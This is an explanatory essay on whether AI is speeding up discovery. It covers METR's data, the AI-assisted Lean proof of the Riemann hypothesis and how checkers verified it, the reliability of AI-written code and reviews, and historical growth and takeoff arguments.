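Individual discoveries make news for many reasons, so news coverage alone can't show whether discovery as a whole has accelerated. In August 2026, METR collected public records from three areas and looked for changes in trend around the start of the year. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

| Area | Example | METR's reading |
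|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July | Some acceleration, hard to measure |
| Optimising algorithms | The chess program Stockfish still improves by about 50 rating points a year | No clear acceleration |

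Software vulnerabilities are the strongest evidence that AI can find faults nobody had noticed. AI discovered at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL. Notable organisations published around 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April (Epoch AI, 2026). Known attacks have grown much more slowly than known vulnerabilities, though attacks can come months or years after disclosure.

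It is often unclear how much AI contributed to finding a vulnerability. Only 1.3 percent of Microsoft's vulnerabilities in 2026 carry any mark of AI involvement, and METR suggests that people may simply be spending much more on looking for flaws, with or without AI. The task is also quite well defined. Anthropic essentially asked the AI to find a security vulnerability in a given program, and a working attack proves that the vulnerability exists. An agent can find many faults of a familiar kind without ever considering whether a program has a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

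METR found that in 2026 AI helped solve three math problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. It considers this weak evidence of acceleration because such solutions are rare. The number of papers has risen, but that is a better measure of activity than of discovery.

The lack of acceleration in algorithms matters most for a software-only explosion. None of the seven records METR examined showed a clear change in slope. AI set the latest acknowledged record in a contest to train an image recogniser quickly, cutting the time by about 23 percent, but that isn't exceptional for the contest. METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling, given how often AI companies announce improvements of this kind. One possible explanation is that the companies keep most of their discoveries secret. METR's later findings at Anthropic are consistent with this, although the speed-up there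 may have come partly from causes other than better algorithms.

These records are almost no evidence of whether AI can pose good problems. Lists of open problems measure progress on questions that people have asked, and contests have a fixed target. METR quotes an extreme forecast that the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki made in August. He wrote that by the end of 2026 machines would have solved 99 percent of current mathematical questions, few of which people would understand, but even he assumed that there would be new questions.

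There is less evidence that AI systems can pose new problems than there is for any of the other abilities. The agents in the shadow evaluations proposed sensible hypotheses, but only within questions they had been given. Science News' *Have we entered a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery?* reports that researchers think today's AI can't match leaps of insight on the scale of continental drift or special relativity. That standard is too high, since hardly any human scientist meets it. A fairer test would count how often specialists set aside their current work to pursue a question that a machine suggested.

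## Proofs and programs accepted before anyone understands them

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no paper. Within a day there was very good evidence that the proof was correct, though nobody could explain all of it, not even Alpöge. Programmers also accept AI-written code that they don't fully understand, with much weaker checks.

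### What Riemann conjectured

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. For the first trillion numbers, the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes, which differs from the true count by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Counting can check the error only up to some finite number, so mathematicians want a proven limit on how large it can get.

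If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error never gets much larger than the square root of the number. Lowell Schoenfeld worked out an exact version in 1976. For any x from 2,657 upwards, the hypothesis implies that the error is less than

√x · ln(x) / 8π

For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, so the actual error is comfortably inside it.

Bernhard Riemann's original statement, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a "real" part and an "imaginary" part) and returns another. Each point where the function equals zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the real part of that point determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with a real part of 0.6, for example, adds a wave of roughly size x^0.6. Riemann conjectured that every zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If he was right,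 all the waves grow like √x. The wave from a single exception at 0.6 would eventually outgrow the rest. At x = 10^24, x^0.6 is about 250 times as large as √x.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis, which covers the functions that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Mathematicians had already proved large parts of number theory by assuming this version is true.

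### Six weeks with Claude

The note includes a timeline that Alpöge says Claude compiled. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of the serious work to 6 October and the breakthrough to 15 November, when Alpöge combined several methods. The last entry, for 16 November, is just "GRH", short for the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The opening entry, "Stepanov determinant", may not refer to Alpöge's own work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, takes it to mean an announcement by OpenAI.

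Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument solved a simpler problem of the same kind, counting the solutions of certain equations instead of primes. In outline, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, just as x³ has three zeros at x = 0. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has five at every solution, there can't be more than 20 solutions. Forcing more repeats without raising the degree lowers this limit.

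Mathematicians usually detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no good equivalent of differentiation. Alpöge instead uses a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a tension between divisibility and size. A positive whole number divisible by 1,024 must be at least 1,024, so a limit on a number's size also limits how divisible it can be.

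By his own account, Alpöge saw that two ideas worked together in a toy version of the problem, and he guided the work to the right setting for primes. Claude then produced dozens of steps that amazed him, and he writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". His example of such a step is the length of the chain. To control a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested about √X lifts, each taking the role of one repeated zero.

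IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician who claims to have proved the hypothesis with Claude says he has not mastered all of the mathematics, particularly the theory of higher-rank automorphic forms. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he warns that his description of Claude's part, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He had been more cautious in August, after Claude increased the share of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis. Anthropic said at the time that he and a colleague examined that result to understand it while Claude and another employee prepared the Lean version.

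There is no independent evidence of who contributed what. The announcement didn't identify the version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) wonders how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill in using AI and how much better models and more computing power. Other mathematicians would need the same access before anyone could tell.

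The timing also invited suspicion, because Alpöge published the proof one day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible", wrote that he had "a constraint to respect", and denied the cynical explanation. The reason for the date does not affect whether the proof is correct, and other people could check the proof for themselves.

### What the checkers established

On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The first is a non-profit that develops Lean, and the second supports Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. They expressed "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes at length.

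Much of that confidence rests on Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without an error and then ran independently written checkers. One accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one checker is unlikely to turn up in another written in a different language. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

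A dishonest author might try to fool the checker instead of proving the theorem. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute and Hernández (2025) considered how people could trick Lean, and Hernández distinguished such tricks from claims that state the wrong theorem. To guard against tricks, the verifiers worked from an inert export, which contains the proof's logical steps but none of the original code that might have interfered with the check.

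The proof might also have assumed something it needed to prove. Lean allows an author to add an axiom, and someone who added "the Riemann hypothesis is true" could then prove the hypothesis in one line. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms. One lets mathematicians treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets them pick an item from any nonempty collection, and the third lets them treat equivalent objects as the same object. Most mathematicians use these principles without questioning them.

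A more recent result shows why the list of axioms matters. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. An independent check confirmed that its code compiles and uses exactly the three external axioms the company had disclosed. Each axiom stands for a published theorem, so someone still has to compare the formal versions with the published ones. Until then, a checker's approval means only that the result follows if the three axioms are right.

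The proof of the original hypothesis doesn't have that problem, but the formal statement of the hypothesis could still have been wrong. Luckily for the verifiers, Loeffler and Stoll had already written one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how they added the zeta function and a statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, well before anyone had a proof to fit to it.

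Even a short statement like this one needs care. The zeta function has no value at 1, where it becomes infinite, but Lean requires every function to return a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there. The formal hypothesis explicitly excludes that point. If it didn't, and the assigned value were zero, the formal hypothesis would be false for a reason unrelated to primes.

A reader can learn what Alpöge proved without reading nearly all of the code. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray (2026) identifies two files that contain the whole claim. The first defines four propositions, and the second proves them and Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis by citing results from the remaining 175,185 files. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis, which would help expose a faulty definition.

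Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That is slightly too strong, because Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could be faulty. But Loeffler and Stoll had used the same family of functions to prove an established theorem about primes, which would probably have exposed a serious mistake. Mathematicians who read an ordinary paper of even a few hundred pages rarely have evidence this good that every step is right.

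### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Many news reports said that the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge had given that figure in his note to explain why he was releasing only the code. On 23 November, he apologised and said the figure had been a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The 17 million lines of code were real, but he conceded that many were unnecessary.

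Volunteers had trouble shortening the proof. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one file contained comments. The final argument took up 6.6 percent of the code, and the rest built the tools it needed, many of them from advanced theories that Mathlib lacked. The volunteers' software could identify only about 8 percent of the code as unused, and the version without that code didn't compile.

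On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic employees published two much shorter versions in Sernau's *grh-lean*. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while the people mostly gave direction and advice. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for things to simplify, and packed it up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, but the compact version compiles on an ordinary computer in an hour or two.

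Other people have started to write the argument out in prose. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explains the basic argument in 15 steps. Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that few people would understand the machines' answers, has written one of the longest explanations.

| Version | Length | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's release | 17.4 million lines of Lean | Alpöge and Claude |
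| Sernau's readable version | about 300,000 lines of Lean | Claude, under Anthropic staff |
| Sernau's compact version | about 76,000 lines of Lean | Claude, under Anthropic staff |
| Rubinstein's exposition, second draft | 265 pages, incomplete | Rubinstein, with three AI tools |
| Naskręcki's exposition | 1,155 pages | Naskręcki, with substantial help from AI |
| Exposition from the rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | Project contributors, with substantial help from AI |

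Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), gives some idea of what understanding the proof might involve. It divides the argument into 14 components, but almost all the difficulty is in one estimate, which limits a weighted sum over primes throughout certain long ranges of numbers. A zero with a real part above ½ would eventually violate this limit, so there can't be any. The zeta function is symmetrical about ½, which rules out misplaced zeros below it as well. Specialists already know how to do these last two steps, so they can concentrate on how the chain of theta lifts produces the estimate.

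Simplifying a formal proof is much safer than simplifying an ordinary one, because a checker such as Lean can confirm that each new version still proves the same theorem. But an AI-assisted explanation of a correct proof can still be wrong, for example if it gives a plausible but mistaken reason why a step works. Lean can't detect this because the explanation isn't part of the code.

### Where acceptance stands

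By early December, the original proof and the compact one had both passed several independent computer checks. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November and found no errors. Root.cz, which followed events up to 30 November, found some terminological and technical objections but no documented error that would refute the proof. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, had told The New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. No one had yet completed an independent human review of the whole argument.

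The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, and it requires more than a formal check. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists the institute's conditions, which include an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. No paper has appeared, so the two-year wait doesn't seem to have begun.

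On the same day, Ravi Vakil (2026) posted another claimed proof in *Hurried Announcement*. It was a draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford had spent months going through it, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems. Persiflage doubts that Masullo's proof will succeed, but also distrusts such reports, because ChatGPT often makes easily fixed errors sound serious.

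Masullo's draft is 940 pages long, and mathematicians may need months to decide whether it works. He can presumably explain what he was trying to do on every page. Alpöge can't do that for his proof, but mathematicians have far better evidence that it is correct than for Masullo's. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. His objection is part of a wider dispute about what proofs are for, and both sides can accept that the theorem is true.

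### Navier–Stokes, 722 manuscripts and First Proof

Most mathematical results from AI have not been checked this thoroughly. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had settled a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The company claimed that a flow that starts out smooth can break down in a finite time, for instance by reaching infinite speed at some point.

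Press accounts disagree about how much OpenAI solved. Scientific American treats the result as a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the second ever solved. Hindustan Times says the result concerns a "forced" version of the problem, in which an outside force pushes on the fluid. Business Today, drawing on The Guardian, says OpenAI helped solve part of the problem, using 10,000 AI systems at a cost of $15 million.

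These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. The Clay Institute's official problem offers a choice of four statements to prove, and the two that describe a breakdown allow a smooth outside force. A proof of breakdown under such a force could therefore qualify for the prize without settling whether a fluid can break down on its own, which many people would consider the more natural question. A proof assistant can check a proof of either statement, but people have to decide which one they care about, as nearly everyone already had with the Riemann hypothesis.

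A checker also can't show who had an idea first. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a related problem with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of their method. OpenAI denied this. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, but it got little attention because Alpöge released the Riemann proof the same day.

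In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the model behind the Navier–Stokes work. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the release. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results it hadn't formalised could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

For a formalised result, a specialist needs to check only the statement, the definitions and the axioms, which might take an afternoon. For other results, someone has to read the proof. Suppose 300 of the manuscripts had no formal proof and 95 percent of those were correct. About 15 would be wrong, and nobody could tell which ones without examining all 300. At two weeks each, that would take one specialist nearly 12 years.

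Writing a result up in prose doesn't necessarily make it easier to check. In August, Alpöge announced that a six-dimensional sphere has what geometers call a complex structure, and provided a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written" that readers would struggle with it. This makes Alpöge's decision in November to publish only code look more reasonable.

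Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, a test of ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers but kept them encrypted until AI developers had tried the questions for a week. The AI answers had to be proofs, so experts had to read and judge them.

Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, answered six of the ten questions correctly in the judgment of most of the experts who assessed its answers, but the experts disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI first thought six of its own answers were probably right, then concluded that one of them was wrong. Ten questions are too few for a precise success rate. The disagreement is more informative, because it was hard to establish which proofs were correct even though they were short enough for people to read and specialists had just answered the same questions.

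Expert grading has advantages over Lean. A grader can see that an answer proves the intended result except for a small gap that anyone could fill, whereas Lean would reject it. A grader may also learn something from a failed attempt. But graders are expensive, and they have to start over with each answer. *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which objects to a contest in which people prompt AI to solve open problems, complains that such events leave mathematicians to check the answers without pay.

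Formalisation moves much of the work of checking a proof back to whoever produced it. In the Riemann case, Alpöge and Claude had already formalised the whole proof, so the community could verify it in a day. Explaining the proof has fallen largely to other people and is taking much longer.

### Programs without a theorem

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line. The equivalent for a program would be an exact specification of everything it should do, and most programs don't have one.

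Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of names and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that returns an empty list meets that specification. To rule this out, the specification must also require that the output contain the same names as the input. Those two conditions are enough for a sorting program, but nobody could write down everything that people expect of a web browser.

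According to Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean in 2013 to prove code correct. Proof assistants can do this well when the goal is exact, as it is for the Riemann checkers, con-leche and con-ron. A proof checker must never accept an invalid proof, and that requirement is precise enough for people to prove that both checkers satisfy it.

Programmers usually have to rely on tests instead. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Passing shows that the program works for that input, but the number of possible inputs is usually enormous. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. Good programmers choose inputs likely to cause trouble, but they can test only for the kinds of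 trouble they have thought of. If an AI writes both the program and its tests, it may make the same mistake about the task in both, and every test will then pass even though the program is wrong.

Tests are even weaker for some of the code that matters most to an intelligence explosion. A mistake in a program that trains an AI model often doesn't crash the program. The training finishes and produces a model that works slightly less well than it should have, and the researchers may never learn of the mistake.

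The other usual safeguard is review, in which a colleague reads a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it into the shared code. If the change later causes problems, someone can revert (undo) it. A study of 802 developers (He et al., 2026) found that with AI they submitted pull requests at 2.09 times their baseline rate, while the share merged and the share later reverted both stayed about the same.

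This is fairly good news about the quality of AI-assisted code, since reviewers should have rejected or later reverted a larger share of pull requests if AI had filled them with obvious rubbish. But at the same rates, more changes still mean more faults. Suppose developers used to submit 100 changes a month, of which colleagues merged 80 and later reverted two. At 2.09 times the volume, they would merge about 167 and revert about four. The team would have about twice as many problems to deal with each month, along with twice as many useful changes.

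The flat merge rate is also hard to interpret. Reviewers who had twice as much to read must have spent twice as long reading, had help (perhaps from AI), or given each change less attention. If they had become less careful, they might have kept approving the same share of changes while understanding less of them. The revert rate would reflect only the resulting mistakes that someone noticed and traced to a particular change. It wouldn't reflect an undiscovered security flaw, or code that works today but will be hard to modify next year.

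Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. Part of the difference may be that AI makes it easy to start projects that nobody finishes, or to make many small changes that are released together. Part may come from the work people still have to do to release software, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks when the parts are combined.

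Neither study measures understanding directly, but they suggest that producing and accepting code have sped up more than using it, which fits the idea that each happens at its own rate. The numbers probably understate what the newest AI systems can do, since both studies cover earlier ones.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

A port of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, involved far more code than anyone could have reviewed in the time. A port moves a program to another language or system while keeping its behaviour the same. With AI doing the writing, the port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days under the direction of one engineer. (Anthropic bought Bun in 2025, so the project also advertised what Anthropic's models can do.)

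The engineer can't have read it all carefully. Reading 535,496 lines in 11 days would mean about 50 lines a minute for 16 hours a day. At a more realistic 400 lines an hour, it would take one person about 33 weeks of full-time work. Any confidence the engineer had in the new code must have come mostly from tests, spot checks and knowledge of the old program.

A port is an unusually favourable case for this approach. The old program serves as a rough specification, because engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate any differences. If the port keeps the original's structure, people who know the original may also understand how the new version is organised. A company that asked AI for half a million lines of entirely new software would have neither advantage.

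Comparing a ported program with the original tests only the inputs that someone tries, and it counts old bugs as correct behaviour. The two programs can also give identical answers but differ in speed, memory use or security. Many of the faults would appear only after people started using the new version.

The Bun port involved about a thirtieth as much code as the Riemann proof, but its users have less assurance that it is correct. A formal proof has to meet one precise requirement, and several programs have confirmed that the Riemann proof does, but there is no such requirement for Bun. However, a fault in Bun can be fixed when someone finds it, and most of the program will keep working in the meantime, while a single invalid step could make the whole proof invalid.

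### Who will do the reviewing

When tests fail, somebody has to understand code well enough to find out why. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers acquire that ability when AI helps them. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Only half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without help.

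The engineers who had used AI averaged 50 percent, and the others averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs when checking a machine's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily have been due to chance.

How the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Those who handed over the whole task generally did badly on the quiz, while those who asked the AI for explanations, or asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, did much better. This part of the evidence is weaker because the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

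Participants used one library in a short session and took a quiz right afterwards, so the experiment can't show what happens over years. Experienced engineers who already know how to debug might lose very little by delegating. The result is more worrying for people at the start of their careers, who used to learn by writing the kind of code that companies now give to AI. A company could have junior staff write some code by hand, or explain AI-written code to a colleague before merging it, but either practice would somewhat slow down the work that the company adopted AI to speed up.

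## What earlier accelerations of knowledge and growth suggest

Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so people on both sides of the debate look for past events that resemble one. Their examples include the spread of farming, the evolution of the human brain, decades of chip-making and a few notoriously long proofs. These are not all examples of the same thing, because growth can accelerate without a loss of understanding, and the reverse is also true. Mathematicians, for instance, may no longer understand a proof that took them decades to write.

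### Farming, industry and whatever comes next

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of world output as a series of growth modes, during each of which output doubles at a steady interval. His preferred fit has three:

| Mode | Time for output to double | Compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
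| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times as fast |

If the next jump is about as large as the earlier ones, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson concluded that anyone who takes the model seriously should expect a change this dramatic within a century.

Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he suggested a cause. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could do most mental work would affect almost everything at once, and companies could make them much faster than people can raise and educate children. The machines wouldn't even need to keep getting smarter. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, by Hanson's measure, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. It might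 then grow a million-fold in two more years. (Hanson expected the new doubling time to be a week to a month. The figures in the article, a doubling time of 15 years now and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, actually work out at three weeks to three months.)

The precision of these forecasts is misleading, because history contains only two jumps between economic modes. If the sizes of such jumps follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 95 percent prediction interval based on two jumps runs from growth half as fast as now to growth nearly 70,000 times as fast. Hanson also counts an earlier jump, from animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years, to the foraging economy. Including it narrows the range to about 40 to 760 times as fast. Much of the apparent regularity therefore depends on comparing the size of brains with the size of an economy, which Hanson admits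 aren't directly comparable.

The preferred fit has also done badly where it can be checked. When Hanson fitted it to the data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the next century, but output grew 37-fold. The full model overestimated growth after 2000. It predicted that output would double about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019, but doubling took all 19 years. Hanson's alternative version, with four modes, did much better on the twentieth century, predicting 35-fold growth, but it puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

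Other people see continuous acceleration in the same record, rather than separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a curve on which the growth rate of output rises by about 46 percent each time output doubles. Such a curve reaches infinity on a finite date, and Roodman's median estimate is 2047. He doesn't expect infinite output, but thinks the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as accelerate. An earlier prediction from this type of curve was wrong. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to the human population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

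Recent growth doesn't fit the accelerating curve well either. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took. The doublings got shorter until the 15-year one that ended in 1975, but the next took 20 years and the one after that was taking even longer. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that productivity has risen by a steady amount each year rather than a steady percentage. That would make the modern record a straight line. The older figures can't settle the question, because historians mostly infer early output from population. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foraging and early farming pretty poor. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who has built an elaborate model, isn't sure that the mathematics gives more insight than arguing in words.

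I would put more weight on the mechanism than on any of the curves.

For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its income on more AI workers, as in the models of software progress. That is a good reason to think growth could accelerate sharply, but it doesn't imply a doubling time of two weeks.

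### A brain four times the size

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky objects to extrapolations like Hanson's because people with much the same brains produced all the growth they extrapolate from. A trend that held while humans did the thinking may not hold once the thinkers can improve themselves. Hanson had warned that people who reason from the details of a new case usually find an excuse to ignore the historical record.

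Yudkowsky looks instead at a period when brains did improve. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, yet people have landed on the Moon. Brains grew even as they became more efficient, and the human brain now uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had quickly stopped being useful, brains should have shrunk, since a smaller, more efficient brain could do the same thinking on less food. Progress also didn't obviously slow down. It took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*.

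Natural selection may have favoured intelligence more and more strongly over that time, so progress could have stayed steady even as improvements got harder to find. Yudkowsky answers this with population genetics. In a population of *N* individuals, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of spreading and needs about 1,800 generations. With a 0.1 percent advantage, the chance is 0.2 percent and the time is about 18,000 generations, or about 450,000 years. If the benefit of each improvement had shrunk very far, the evolution of intelligence would have nearly stopped.

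This is decent evidence that better brains were possible and useful, but poor evidence about speed. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and foraged for nearly all of that time. People reached the Moon using knowledge they had accumulated and passed on, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that it is hard to separate the contributions of individual intelligence, language and population size.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's reply that natural selection wasn't favouring the abilities that turned out to matter. A chimpanzee's success depends very little on technology or science, so selection would not have preserved simple changes that might have made chimpanzees much better at both. Once such abilities became useful, progress looked sudden. AI companies select for usefulness all the time, so they should pick up each simple change as they reach it, and progress should be smoother.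 A commenter compares evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra only when she needs it for relativity. Her earlier training helps her learn it fast, so her algebra improves suddenly even though her physics has improved steadily.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims. He is 50 percent confident that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured culture all along, and 30 percent confident that people will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. If the claims are independent, there is a 15 percent chance that both are true. Ngo still moves only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he is no longer sure that such a detailed dispute is about the right thing.

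He doubts this partly because culture may become useful quite suddenly, whatever selection favours. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 10 people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent it passes through 20, and at 99 percent through 100. A small improvement in copying can therefore greatly increase how much a group accumulates. But another commenter points out that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might still rise smoothly.

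Ngo also expects AI researchers to spend long periods looking in the wrong direction. The switch to reasoning models may be a small example, if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic benefited from it a year later than OpenAI did. A year is far shorter than the millions of years for which something could go undiscovered in evolution, but a year's delay could matter a lot if progress is fast.

In a more ambitious version of the analogy, AI training produces a system that gains abilities far faster than training can add them, as evolution produced human learning. Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The cases differ in at least one important way. A chimpanzee's children inherit almost nothing of what it learned during its life, so human culture made a large difference by letting each generation pass on far more of what it learned. AI companies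 can already save what a model has learned and build on it, so they have less to gain from a similar change.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb give the best-known evidence against easy acceleration in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In their most famous example, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year. The economists also found declines in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

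The size of the decline in research productivity depends on how productivity is defined. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip added a few thousand in 1971 and billions in 2014, so the number added per researcher rose enormously. Bloom and his colleagues have a good reason to use percentages, since economists usually measure growth that way. But by their definition, Philippon's straight line would also look like falling research productivity.

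Even on that definition, the decline doesn't rule out an explosion. At 7 percent a year, each doubling of chip density needed only about 15 percent more research than the one before. Suppose each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, and twice as many researchers worked twice as fast. The first doubling would have taken two years, the next about 14 months and the one after that about eight. Progress would have accelerated even as ideas got harder to find, because the number of researchers would have grown faster than the amount of research each doubling needed. The returns to research, r, would be about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

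Real chip-making didn't accelerate like this because better chips didn't produce more chip engineers. The calculation also counts gains that depended on ever more expensive factories as results of research, so r for research alone is probably lower. For the American economy as a whole, the estimates of Bloom and his colleagues imply an r of only about a third, too low for an explosion even if machines did all the research. Research productivity fell in both cases, so a fall alone doesn't show whether automating research would cause an explosion. Roodman similarly argues that growth in a whole economy can accelerate despite falling returns to research if labour, capital and technology all contribute to one another's growth.

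### What a copied researcher doesn't have to learn

*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Jones, offers one explanation for why research gets harder. Every researcher starts with no knowledge, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation must study longer to reach the frontier, or learn a narrower part of it and work in larger teams. Jones found signs of both among American inventors. Their age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade, they became more specialised, and their teams grew by about 17 percent per decade.

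If a company can copy researchers, it needs far less training per researcher. A million human scientists who each study for twenty years spend twenty million years studying in total, and Yudkowsky describes most of this as duplicated labour. As knowledge grows, training a model might take longer or cost more, but the company wouldn't have to repeat it for every copy. Narrow specialisation should also matter less, since one model can know something about every field.

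Copies can't avoid the burden entirely, because they start to differ as soon as they begin work. If a thousand copies each wrote one page of new findings a day, each would have to read 999 pages a day to keep up. They could specialise, but would then again need to coordinate, or they could wait for the company to train the next model on the findings.

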